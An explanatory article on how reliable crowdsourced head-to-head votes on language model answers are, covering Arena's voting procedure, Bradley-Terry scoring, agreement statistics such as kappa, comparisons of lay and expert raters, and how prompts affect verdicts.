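# How reliable are crowdsourced head-to-head human votes on language model answers?

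## What is a head-to-head vote, and what would make it reliable?

A head-to-head vote is a person's choice between two answers to the same question, made without knowing which language models wrote them. Researchers also call it a pairwise judgement. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that writes text in reply to a typed request, called a prompt. Public websites collect large numbers of these votes and turn them into rankings, which AI companies and researchers cite as evidence of how good a model is. The best-known site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

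Most people who vote there are crowd voters, unpaid and unscreened visitors who usually judge answers to their own prompts. Researchers pay crowdworkers, through an online marketplace, to rate answers to somebody else's prompts. Researchers also compare the crowd's judgement with that of expert raters, whom they choose for subject knowledge or tell to check answers carefully.

### One comparison from start to finish

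Suppose a visitor opens the site's Battle Mode and asks why bread dough has to rest. The site picks two models, sends them the question and shows their answers side by side, without naming the models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes four voting buttons: one for each answer, one for "tie" and one for "both are bad". If she can't decide, she can keep chatting with both models before she votes. Most votes must have followed a single question and pair of answers, though, because conversations in the 2024 data averaged 1.3 turns.

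The models' names appear only after the vote. The site then draws two new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but Arena leaves those votes out of the rankings, according to its *FAQ*, since a voter who knows the names may favour a brand.

Keeping the models anonymous requires filtering, because a visitor can ask a model who made it. Chiang and colleagues removed conversations that contained the name of a model or a company. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site strengthened its screening in July 2025 with a language model that labels prompts meant to expose a model's identity. This filter removes fewer than 4% of votes. Another filter reduces the number of votes on prompts that many people send in identical form, and it discards around 10% of votes. Since September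 2025, the site has also dropped votes from users whose voting looks statistically arbitrary.

A "both are bad" vote is an absolute judgement that neither answer is acceptable. The other three buttons record only how the two answers compare, so they give no information about how good either answer is.

What counts as a vote has also changed over time. In March 2026 Arena began to interrupt a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats with a battle between two randomly drawn models, and it has counted the results since 12 May 2026. People in these chats can pick an answer or skip, and Arena discards the skips, so every counted vote favours one side. The prompts tend to be longer and harder than in ordinary battles, with more coding. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and also answers from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. It now corrects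 for both biases. Scores on the current leaderboard therefore combine votes from two procedures with different voting options and somewhat different users.

### Why compare two answers, and why let voters write the prompts?

A site could instead ask each visitor to grade a single answer from one to ten. Visitors would then need to agree on what a seven means, and Chiang and colleagues judged it difficult to set a consistent grading standard across so many people. A comparison avoids this problem because a harsh grader and a generous one can still agree on which of two answers is better.

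A head-to-head vote doesn't record how strongly the voter preferred one answer, or whether the two answers were excellent or poor. A ranking built from these votes can therefore show which models people prefer to others, but not whether any of them is good enough for a given job.

LMArena lets visitors write their own prompts partly because fixed test questions can leak into the text on which developers train their models, and a model trained on the questions will score too well. Fresh prompts make this less likely, and LMArena has estimated that around 70% of each month's prompts are fresh. Chiang and colleagues also wanted variety, and expected people to be more willing to take part if they got free answers to their own questions. By January 2024 the prompts covered more than 100 languages, although 77% were in English.

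Another advantage of having people vote on answers to their own questions is that they know why they asked, so they can tell whether an answer met their need. But people often ask questions because they do not know the answer, which makes them poor judges of whether a reply is true.

Each pair of text answers gets one vote, from the person who wrote the prompt. Even millions of votes therefore don't normally show how often two people would agree on the same pair. Arena noted that its video leaderboards, added in August 2025, were its first to let several people vote on the same pair, but in March 2026 it restricted video votes to prompt authors too.

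### How votes become scores

Arena's leaderboards rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from the 1950s for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives every language model a single number, its Bradley-Terry score, written s. The chance that model i wins a vote against model j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives a probability of one half. As i's lead grows, the probability approaches 1. The difference s_i − s_j is the natural logarithm of the odds that i wins, so if i wins three votes for every one j wins, the difference is ln 3, or about 1.1.

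A computer searches for the scores that would make the votes actually cast most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so the analyst has to fix one score by convention. The formula uses only comparisons, so a "both are bad" vote must be counted as a tie or dropped.

Raw scores are small decimals, and Arena converts them to the scale used for chess ratings. On that scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so one unit of s is 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. Arena also adds 1,000 to every score, which does not change the predictions.

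A model with a 50-point lead over another should win about 57% of the votes between them, counting each tie as half a win. The calculation is 50 / 174 ≈ 0.29, then 1 / (1 + exp(−0.29)) ≈ 0.57. The same calculation gives these win rates for other leads.

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

These percentages are a useful corrective to the look of a ranked list. On 22 November 2026 the top model on Arena's text leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 points and the tenth, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, had 1,501. The gap of 26 points implies that first place would beat tenth place in about 54% of votes. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small and very cheap model at 1,305 points, should win more than a fifth of its votes against the leader. The leading places were once much further apart. In the first ranking,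 which covered nine models and appeared in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), 87 points separated first place from second, enough for the leader to win about 62% of the time. (LMSYS was the research group, centred on the University of California, Berkeley, that built the site.)

The formula also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C, then A should win about 69% against C. The text leaderboard can't do without these predictions, because its 427 models form about 91,000 possible pairs and its 9.2 million votes average only about 100 per pair. The votes are also spread unevenly. For example, a model that left the site in 2023 never met one that arrived in 2026. The accuracy of the predictions depends on how well one number can capture a model's strength. If A is better at code and C at poetry, the outcome will depend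 on what people ask. The scores are then still the best fit to the votes, but they describe an average over a particular mix of prompts.

The site first used the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. Elo adjusts both ratings after every game, in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected results, so recent games weigh more than old ones. That suits chess players, whose strength changes over time, but a language model with fixed weights stays the same, and the ratings fluctuated more than LMSYS wanted. In December 2023, in a second post titled *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS announced the switch to Bradley-Terry, which uses the whole history at once and ignores the order of the votes. The two methods produced almost the same ranking, but Bradley-Terry gave steadier scores and better estimates of their uncertainty. LMSYS acknowledged that the assumption of fixed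 strength fails if a company that runs its own model changes it without notice.

Arena corrects for bias toward the left-hand answer by adding a term, b, to the difference in scores in the equation whenever the bias could operate, and it estimates the size of b from the data. Style control works the same way, but uses measured features such as length and formatting instead of position. LMArena made its ranking code public as *Arena-Rank*, so outsiders can refit the scores from the sets of votes that the company releases.

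### The platform's scale and what the votes are for

In its first week, the site gathered about 4,700 valid votes. By January 2024, the total had reached around 240,000, from some 90,000 users. The project became a company in April 2025 (The Next Web, 2026) and announced its present name, Arena, on 28 January 2026. On 29 June 2026, its chief executive and co-founder, Anastasios Angelopoulos, wrote in *$100M in eight months* that the platform had over 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. News reports have since repeated these figures.

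That total covers the whole company. The 50 million votes LMArena reported in January 2026 included text, images, video, web development and search. The text leaderboard, which most people mean when they cite the site, had 9,241,799 votes on 22 November 2026. That is still a very large sample, but only about a ninth of the headline total.

The votes are used for more than the public rankings. Developers send unreleased models to the site under code names, which Arena describes as a way for companies to find the best of many variants. Arena says in *How It Works* that it shares some of its visitors' feedback with developers to help them build better models. It also sells evaluations to AI companies, a business that passed $100 million in annualized revenue within eight months of its launch, so some of the companies it ranks are also its customers. Because the votes help shape the models, if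 voters reward something other than quality, developers who follow the votes will produce more of it.

### Reliability and validity

Whether we can trust a vote depends on its reliability and validity, which are easy to confuse. Reliability is how often the same comparison would get the same verdict from another judge or at another time. Validity is how well the verdict reflects the quality we want to measure, such as correctness.

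Votes can be reliable without being valid. For example, 100 people might compare two answers about when Norway left its union with Sweden. One answer is "1905", which is right. The other gives 1814, in three neat paragraphs with a heading. If 95 of the 100 choose the longer answer, the vote is highly reliable, in that another 100 people would probably produce much the same result. But it is not a valid measure of correctness, because it favors the wrong answer. It might still be a valid measure of which answer people enjoy reading, so a vote's validity depends on what it is meant to measure.

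Conversely, pooled votes can give the right result even when individual voters agree barely more often than chance. Suppose each voter independently has a 55% chance of picking the correct answer. Two such voters will agree only 50.5% of the time, and a single vote is nearly useless. Yet the majority among 1,001 of these voters will be right more than 99.9% of the time. Pooling enough votes can make up for unreliable voters, provided that their errors are independent and they are at least slightly more likely to be right than wrong. In the Norway example, voters are more likely to be wrong, so adding more of them would only make the wrong result look more certain.

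In 2023, LMSYS rated the March version of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 1,201 points and the June version at 1,152, a gap that implies the older version would win about 57% of votes against the newer one. LMSYS offered three possible explanations: the users and their prompts might have changed between the two periods, the older version had left the site before some of the newer models arrived and so had never faced them, or people might really prefer the older version. LMSYS put the older version back and collected 1,000 new votes, and the version's results held up. That consistency is evidence of reliability, but it doesn't show whether the older version was more accurate or just more pleasant to deal with.

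Validity is hardest to achieve when judging an answer requires evidence from outside it. A retrieval-augmented system is a language model that answers from documents found by a search step. The quality of its answers depends partly on support, meaning whether a source states or implies the claim attached to it, and a voter who sees only the answer cannot judge that.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of reliability is the agreement rate: the share of comparisons on which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to read and easy to overrate, because two people who vote at random will also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

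kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here "observed" is the agreement rate, and "chance" is the agreement rate expected if the two judges voted independently, each keeping to their usual mix of verdicts. To compute "chance", one multiplies the two judges' shares for each verdict and adds the products. A kappa of 0 means the judges agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 means full agreement.

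If two judges agree on 80 of 100 comparisons and each picks the left answer half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If both instead pick the left answer 90% of the time out of habit, chance agreement rises to 0.82, and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of about −0.11. The judges then agree slightly less often than their shared habit alone would predict, so the 80% is little evidence that they judge the answers alike.

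The number of buttons also affects how often judges agree by chance. If two judges each choose either preference button 35% of the time per button, and "tie" and "both are bad" 15% of the time each, chance agreement falls to 0.29, and 80% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.72. Some studies drop ties before calculating agreement, which removes many of the closest cases and usually raises the rate. Two published rates are comparable only if the judges had the same options and the researchers discarded the same kinds of votes.

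Neither measure can be calculated from Arena's text votes alone, because each comparison gets only one vote. Researchers have to show stored conversations to a second judge, as Chiang and colleagues did when they compared crowd votes with those of expert raters and reported good agreement. The second judge did not write the prompt and has to guess what its author wanted, so some disagreement will reflect different needs rather than an error by either person. Experts also disagree with each other. A crowd voter who agrees with an expert 75% of the time is doing poorly if two experts agree 95% of the time, but about as well as anyone could if they agree 78% of the time.

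## Do ordinary voters agree with experts?

Chatbot Arena's developers compared crowd voters with expert raters in their 2024 paper and reported high agreement. The models in that test are long obsolete. The paper's figures support the ranking of models, but they are weak evidence about the reliability of individual votes.

### The 2024 validation

LMSYS drew 160 battles at random from two pairings. These matched GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model, against two much weaker models, Llama-2-13b (a small open model from Meta) and GPT-3.5-Turbo (an older OpenAI model). Graduate students at Berkeley served as the expert raters. They saw the prompts and answers without the models' names, and LMSYS asked them to fact-check the answers with outside sources such as a search engine. Each battle took them three to five minutes on average. LMSYS did not describe them as specialists in the prompts'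 subjects, so the test mainly compared ordinary voting with careful checking.

Crowd voters agreed with an expert in 72.8% to 83.1% of battles. The two experts agreed with each other in 89.8% of the battles against Llama and 79.4% of those against GPT-3.5. LMSYS attributed most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no single right answer, and most of the crowd's extra disagreement to mistakes and overlooked factual errors.

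The crowd and both experts usually preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama and GPT-3.5, but the experts did so more often. GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama in 81.2% of the crowd's votes, 89.4% of one expert's and 86.9% of the other's. Against GPT-3.5, the figures were 76.3%, 82.5% and 89.4%. On Arena's scale, GPT-4-Turbo's lead over Llama was about 250 points in the crowd's votes and 330 to 370 points in the experts'. Careless voting would produce a smaller gap like the crowd's, because random clicks pull every win rate toward 50%.

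### How much of the agreement is chance?

High agreement is easy to reach when one model wins nearly every battle. Assuming no verdict was a tie, a person who always picked GPT-4-Turbo would have agreed with Expert 1 in 89.4% of the Llama battles, compared with 72.8% for the crowd. In all four comparisons between the crowd and an expert, this rule would have matched the expert more often than the crowd did.

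Kappa is a more formal way to show the same thing. The kappas below are calculated from LMSYS's published percentages and assume two-way votes, because LMSYS did not state how it treated ties. In the Llama pairing, the crowd picked GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time and Expert 1 picked it 89.4% of the time. By chance, both would pick it in 0.812 × 0.894 = 72.6% of battles and both would pick Llama in 0.188 × 0.106 = 2.0%. Chance agreement is therefore 74.6%, slightly more than the 72.8% that LMSYS observed.

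| GPT-4-Turbo against | Judges compared | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | Crowd and Expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
| Llama-2-13b | Crowd and Expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
| Llama-2-13b | Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and Expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and Expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
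| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

The crowd seems unreliable in the Llama battles. Based on the percentages, when Expert 1 preferred Llama's answer, Expert 2 did too about 64% of the time, while the crowd voter did so only about 10% of the time. The crowd chose Llama in nearly a fifth of all battles, but mostly in ones where the experts thought it had lost. In the GPT-3.5 battles, however, the crowd agreed with each expert more than the experts agreed with each other, so it is hard to treat either expert as the standard for judging the crowd.

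These kappas are rough estimates. Even if LMSYS used 160 battles for each pairing, sampling error could move any of them by about 0.2 in either direction. Ties would change them too. Some of the Llama agreement rates don't match any whole number of battles out of 160 (116 would be 72.5% and 117 would be 73.1%), so LMSYS probably left some battles out, and the win rates may cover a slightly different set of battles.

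A kappa near zero does not mean that people voted at random, since random voters would have given GPT-4-Turbo half the wins, not four-fifths. When one model is much stronger, kappa can be low even if raters mostly agree, because it counts their shared, well-founded preference for that model as chance agreement. The validation is good evidence that crowds and careful checkers agree on which of two very unequal models is better, but poor evidence that they agree on the battles where the weaker model gave the better answer. Such battles matter more now that the leading models are so closely matched.

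Surge AI, a company that sells paid human ratings to AI developers, judged the site much more harshly. It disagreed with 52% of the 500 leaderboard votes it analysed. In one of its two examples, a voter preferred an answer that misplaced a line of Dorothy's in *The Wizard of Oz*. In the other, a voter preferred an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch one. The second vote is plainly wrong, because the round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

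Two bad votes don't establish a rate, though, and Surge published no protocol for the audit. It did not explain how it chose the 500 votes, who judged them, whether the judges knew the crowd's choice or how it counted ties. The meaning of the 52% disagreement rate depends on these details. If only two verdicts were possible, the crowd agreed with the judges slightly less often than a coin flip would. With four buttons, and the mix of verdicts in the previous section's example, chance agreement is only 29%, so agreeing on 48% of votes gives a kappa of about 0.27. That would fall within the range of the LMSYS results. Surge also has a commercial interest in the idea that unpaid votes are worthless, so its figure is best treated as a criticism supported by two good examples.

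### When lay people and trained people judge the same text

In newer studies of particular fields, researchers gave the same material to lay people and trained people. The lay participants were mostly crowdworkers judging text that someone else had requested, so the results apply only partly to crowd voters.

The clearest case is emotional support. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The researchers then checked whether the replies soothed the writer, offered another way to see the situation, or endorsed the writer's account of what happened and who was to blame. Endorsement can do harm when that account is mistaken, and it is easy to miss because it has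 the same warm tone as comfort.

Two raters from a university counselling programme coded 60 of the replies, and 94 American adults judged a pool of 90 that included them. The trained raters agreed on 30 instances of endorsement. A majority of the lay raters caught 18 of these, or 60%, compared with 86% of the instances of soothing. The lay raters also found the three versions about equally helpful, with average scores between 2.73 and 2.87 out of 4. Yet in the full set, which two LLM judges coded, the friend endorsed more and challenged less than the therapist. A vote on which reply was more helpful would probably not have shown that difference.

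The counselling raters were an imperfect standard too, since their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsement. The lay raters missed 12 of the 30 instances on which the counselling raters agreed, even though these were presumably the more obvious ones. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

Crowdworkers' ratings of news summaries show a different failure. SummEval, a public collection from 2021, holds 1,600 machine-written summaries. Five crowdworkers and three summarization experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 on each of four criteria: coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, note that the crowdworkers' scores on the four criteria rose and fell together, as if each worker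 had based all four on one general impression. The experts distinguished the criteria better. Scores based on a general impression can hide the fact that a fluent summary contradicts its source.

Haldar and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa and uses the same scale, but also handles graded scores and more than two raters. Alpha between the crowd and the experts was −0.39 for fluency. Alpha can be negative just because one group scores more harshly, so this doesn't prove that the crowd ranked the summaries in the opposite order from the experts, but the crowd's scores clearly could not replace the experts' scores.

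Agreement within each group would not have revealed this. The crowdworkers' alpha was 0.49, while the experts' was only 0.41 in their first round, so anyone who looked only at reliability at that point would have picked the crowd as the better panel. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they corrected their scores.

Crowdworkers also do poorly on tasks with written definitions, where taste should matter less. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) took 20 texts from each of 14 papers in which people had sorted texts into categories. Agreement with the human coders, measured by alpha, averaged 0.20 for crowdworkers and 0.33 for language models, and the models came closer to the coders in 11 of the 14 papers. Both alphas are low, so the tasks were hard for everyone. The crowdworkers did, however, find the same texts ambiguous as the other groups.

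### Arenas for experts

One response is to have researchers cast the head-to-head votes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, built a platform for questions about scientific literature. It gives two models the same passages from research papers and shows the user both answers, with citations. The 102 researchers in the first phase came from the natural sciences, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. The platform has collected 20,832 votes.

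To measure reliability, the team gave 400 pairs of answers to a second researcher with a similar background. The two agreed 82% of the time, with agreement ranging from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare. When the same researchers judged pairs again at least two weeks later, they repeated their verdict 94% of the time.

That 82% is about the same as the best crowd-expert rate in the 2024 validation, 83.1%, but it reflects much more agreement beyond chance. SciArena's votes split almost evenly between the left and right answers, so chance agreement was low. Zhao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.76, using a version that gives partial credit for near misses. If the 400 pairs had the same mix of verdicts as the full set of votes, the ordinary kappa would be about 0.70, compared with 0.42 for Chatbot Arena.

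SciArena also accepts votes from the wider research community, but the evidence on those is weaker. Three of the paper's authors reviewed 150 such votes and felt able to judge 133. They called 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong. The 9% error rate is low, but the reviewers were assessing their own platform, and they were rating votes already cast, which is easier to agree with than to reach independently.

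In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran an arena open only to clinicians and checked the licences of those in the United States. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on answers to their own medical questions. Half the votes took 55 seconds or more, and the average was two and a half minutes.

The clinicians explained 153 of their votes. About a third of the explanations praised depth and detail, about a fifth concerned accuracy, and a tenth concerned references. Some showed expertise, as when one clinician recognised a structure typical of Alzheimer's disease in a microscope image and rejected the answer that had invented a different one. But bold text also raised an answer's chance of winning, even after the researchers allowed for length and other formatting. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that wrong but persuasive answers may still do too well. The clinicians had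 the knowledge to catch errors, but nobody required them to check every claim, whereas LMSYS had asked its graduate students to do so.

The expert rankings on MedArena and SciArena contain some surprises. Clinicians voting on MedArena preferred GPT-4o to o1, an OpenAI model designed to reason at length before answering. In January 2026, researchers' votes on SciArena put OpenAI's o3 first, ahead of newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. These results may not reflect a difference between experts and ordinary voters, because neither project asked lay people to vote on the same answers. The surprises could also come from the questions, the choice of models or small samples. In MedArena's main table, for example, the top two models were 25 points apart, with margins of error of about 30 points or more on each.

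Arena's own data show that model rankings can change when only expert prompts are counted. In November 2025 Arena launched an expert leaderboard, which uses only the prompts it classes as the most difficult and expert-level. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models' scores on that leaderboard with their general scores, using data from 1 December 2025. On general prompts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460 and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1,465, practically a tie. On expert prompts, Opus scored 1,545 and Grok scored 1,440. By the Bradley-Terry formula, Opus's expected share of votes in matchups with Grok rises from 49% to 65%.

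LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. That may be part of the reason, but the leaderboard selects by prompt, and voters remain anonymous. Arena's help page refers to "expert contributors", but Arena identifies them by the prompts they wrote. Harder questions could widen the gap between the two models even if the same people voted on both expert and other prompts. LMArena also found that models that reason before answering gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while other models lost 9. Harder questions would likely have that effect whoever was voting. The comparison shows that the ranking depends on which prompts are included, but it doesn't show how much of the change comes from expertise.

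### Experts disagree too

Experts sometimes disagree with each other, so their judgement is not a fixed standard to compare voters against. In programming, an expert can often run the code to see whether it works, but most of the remaining differences are matters of taste. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) studied these differences in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, using 2,944 pairs of code snippets. Both snippets in a pair solved the problem, but one had, for example, more comments or was split into more functions. Seventy-three software experts rated their preferences on a scale from 0 to 5, with three experts judging each pair. For a short program that generates Fibonacci numbers, two experts leaned clearly toward the version with few comments, while the third strongly preferred the version with many. All three had passed a test of their ability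 to tell such versions apart, so a lack of competence does not explain the split. In a separate survey, software engineers also said that the right choice depends on the project and its requirements.

Raters agree even less about research reports. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five raters with graduate degrees, mostly in computer science, to rank long reports written by AI research tools. The raters spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set of three reports but agreed on only 55% of overall preferences. That is a kappa of about 0.1 if ties were rare, or about 0.3 if ties were as common as preferences for each report. In other benchmarks that Hwang and colleagues surveyed, experts agreed 68% to 84% of the time.

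Surprisingly, SciArena's researchers agreed much more often on a similar task. The difference probably comes from how the studies were set up. SciArena's raters had shared training and compared answers that drew on the same passages and appeared in the same plain format. Hwang and colleagues told their raters to follow their own preferences, so one might value coverage and another a direct answer. The reports they compared also came from systems that search and write in different ways. If this explanation is right, some of the apparent consensus among experts comes from telling them what to look for.

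Experts may not be able to state what they look for. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) worked with nine specialists who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. They adjusted a language model to imitate each specialist, first using only the person's background and then adding that person's written scoring criteria. Adding the criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine. This fits the idea that much expert judgement is tacit, although the specialists wrote their criteria after scoring and may have been rationalising, and the imitation method is imperfect.

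People also disagree with themselves, which limits how well anyone can agree with an expert. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons of two answers after three days and favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. This rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

A person's inconsistency limits how often they can agree with anyone else. If a person has an 80% chance of choosing their usual favourite each time they see a pair, their choices in two sessions will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). They can agree with another judge at most 80% of the time, however good that judge is. By the same arithmetic, SciArena's researchers, who repeated their own choices 94% of the time, could agree with another judge at most about 97% of the time. If crowd voters are as changeable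 as those ten participants, some of the disagreement in the 2024 validation was unavoidable, and the crowd's agreement rates were already close to the maximum possible.

An outside expert also has to guess what the asker wanted. One MedArena clinician marked down an answer as unwieldy because they wanted a short one, while many others rewarded detail. When the expert and the voter disagree about something like length, the voter, who asked the question, is usually right.

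### Where expertise changes the verdict

Expertise matters most when the better answer depends on something readers can't see without knowledge or effort, such as a wrong date, an invented structure in a microscope image, or a summary that contradicts its article. A comforting reply that subtly favors one side is another example, although even trained raters find that hard to judge. On such tasks, lay votes can differ systematically from expert verdicts and are weaker evidence. Experts who vote on a quick impression lose much of their advantage, so time and instructions to check matter as well as credentials.

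The person who asked is a better judge of tone, level of detail, coding style and most personal writing than an outside expert, who only adds another preference. Many requests involve both preference and factual accuracy. Someone who wants a short explanation of a drug for a patient can judge whether it is short and clear, but may not notice that the dose is wrong. Arenas such as MedArena and SciArena handle these mixed requests best because their voters know both the purpose of the question and the field. However, these arenas collect fewer votes. MedArena took about eight months to gather 1,571 votes, roughly a third of what Chatbot Arena collected in its first week.

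## How much does the prompt matter?

A vote can show which of two models is better only if the prompt lets one of them give a better answer, and many prompts don't. Both models may answer equally well, the question may have no answer that is better than the others, or the person may have left out something the models needed to know. Votes on such prompts pull win rates toward 50%, however carefully people cast them.

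### When both models answer well

How often this happens depends heavily on the topic. In 2024 LMSYS sorted Arena's prompts into 600 topics, the largest with about 1% of the prompts, and sampled 30 prompts from each of eight topics. GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta, answered them all. GPT-4-Turbo, instead of human voters, picked the better answers, so differences between the people who ask about each topic could not affect the result.

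| Topic | GPT-4's win rate against Llama-2-70b |
|---|---|
| Python game programming | 96.7% |
| Multi-threading in C and C++ | 86.7% |
| Database queries in SQL | 73.3% |
| Poetry | 66.7% |
| Basic Python | 65.0% |
| Wordplay and linguistic analysis | 58.3% |
| Travel itineraries | 58.3% |
| Film recommendations and ratings | 53.3% |

With 30 prompts per topic, the margin of error is as much as 18 percentage points, so the results for films, travel and wordplay are all compatible with a tie. The gap between game programming and films is far too wide to be due to chance. GPT-4-Turbo may have favoured answers from its own family of models, but that alone would not explain why GPT-4's lead varied so much between topics.

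One of the programming prompts asked for a version of Hangman that draws a snowman. GPT-4 wrote the program, while Llama only described the steps. But when a user asked whether *Blind Shaft* or *The Mask of Fu Manchu* came out first, both models gave the right dates in nearly the same words.

A tie can also mean that the judge missed something that might have decided the comparison. GPT-4-Turbo called a tie between two lists of things for a couple to do in Lille, although Llama's list suggested a tour of "the region's excellent wines", such as Chablis and Champagne. Neither wine comes from the area around Lille.

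How well a prompt separates models also depends on which models are competing. The snowman game exposed a weakness in Llama-2-70b, but the leading models of late 2026 can all write a program like that, so the prompt would now do little to separate them.

### When there is no better answer

Some prompts split the vote because people want different things from an answer. In one battle from the 2024 validation, a user pasted a multiple-choice question about the life cycle of plants. GPT-4-Turbo gave only the correct option, and Llama-2-13b gave the same option with two paragraphs of explanation. Someone checking a worksheet would probably prefer the shorter answer, while a student might want the explanation.

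Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested whether effort and clear criteria would remove such disagreements. They recruited four computer science undergraduates who were keen on the subject, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students read answers to open-ended questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" and separately rated each answer's thesis, organisation, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style.

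The researchers calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, for each of the five criteria and each of four model pairs. The 20 kappas ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 and averaged 0.06, so the students agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance. SciArena's trained researchers, who compared answers drawn from the same scientific papers, reached a kappa of roughly 0.7.

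This was a small study, and the students rated separate criteria instead of casting head-to-head votes. Zhao, Rush and Goyal chose separate criteria because they considered a single overall preference even harder to define. But people who disagree about why an answer is better might still agree that it is better, and overall votes would then be somewhat more reliable than these ratings.

The low agreement makes it harder to find careless voters by looking for people who often disagree with others. On open-ended questions, a sincere voter can look much like one who clicks at random.

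Zhao, Rush and Goyal argue that sincere but arbitrary votes are not just noise, because if the leading models do about equally well on much of what people ask, the scores should reflect that. They see a problem only when open-ended questions dominate a leaderboard and hide real differences in other areas. One of their suggestions is to give more weight to the prompts that best distinguish the models.

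An even split carries information, but it is ambiguous. Voters may split evenly because they hardly care which answer they get, or because half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Both cases produce the same Bradley-Terry score. The difference is important to someone choosing a model, because people with strong preferences can gain a lot by picking the model that suits them, but they can't tell from the average which one that is.

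### When the question leaves out what matters

The answer to "Is coffee good for you?" is different for a person with high blood pressure than for most other people. Raters who don't know who is asking have to guess, and their guesses may differ. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined 3,580 prompts from five collections used to test models, including 2,500 from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o classed 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information (some prompts fell into more than one class). Three language models all judged that 1,881 of the prompts, or 53%, needed more context.

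The researchers supplied that context as follow-up questions and answers. For a request to plan five days in Switzerland, the questions covered budget, preferred activities and whether the person was travelling alone. Language models wrote the questions and a range of plausible answers, and GPT-4o chose one consistent set of answers for each prompt. Crowdworkers who checked a sample judged about 76% of the questions important.

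Other crowdworkers then compared answers from three pairs of models under three conditions. Neither the models nor the raters had the context in the first, only the raters had it in the second, and both had it in the third. Three people judged each pair of answers, and Malaviya and colleagues measured how often a rater's verdict matched the majority's.

| Who had the context | Raters' agreement with the majority, across the three model pairs |
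|---|---|
| Nobody | 66% to 71% |
| Raters only | 71% to 75% |
| Models and raters | 74% to 76% |

Three people voting at random would reach about 63% agreement if they chose "tie" as often as each of the other options, and 75% if they never chose it. Without context, then, the crowdworkers may have agreed little more than chance would predict. Context raised agreement only modestly, and just one of the six increases was statistically significant. Agreement was higher, at 77% to 83%, when one answer met more of the stated needs than the other. Raters with the context also gave somewhat fewer reasons about style.

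The context also changed which model won. Without it, GPT-4o lost to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 40% to 49%, with the rest ties. When both models and raters had the context, GPT-4o won 53% to 33%. This reversal is limited evidence about voting, because each result covers fewer than 100 prompts and the original nine-point deficit could easily be luck. The models also wrote new answers when given the context, so GPT-4o may have won because it used the extra information better. When only the raters had the context and judged the original answers, people still preferred Gemini, 51% to 41%. LLM judges switched from Gemini to GPT-4o in that condition, perhaps because they checked the listed needs more mechanically than people did.

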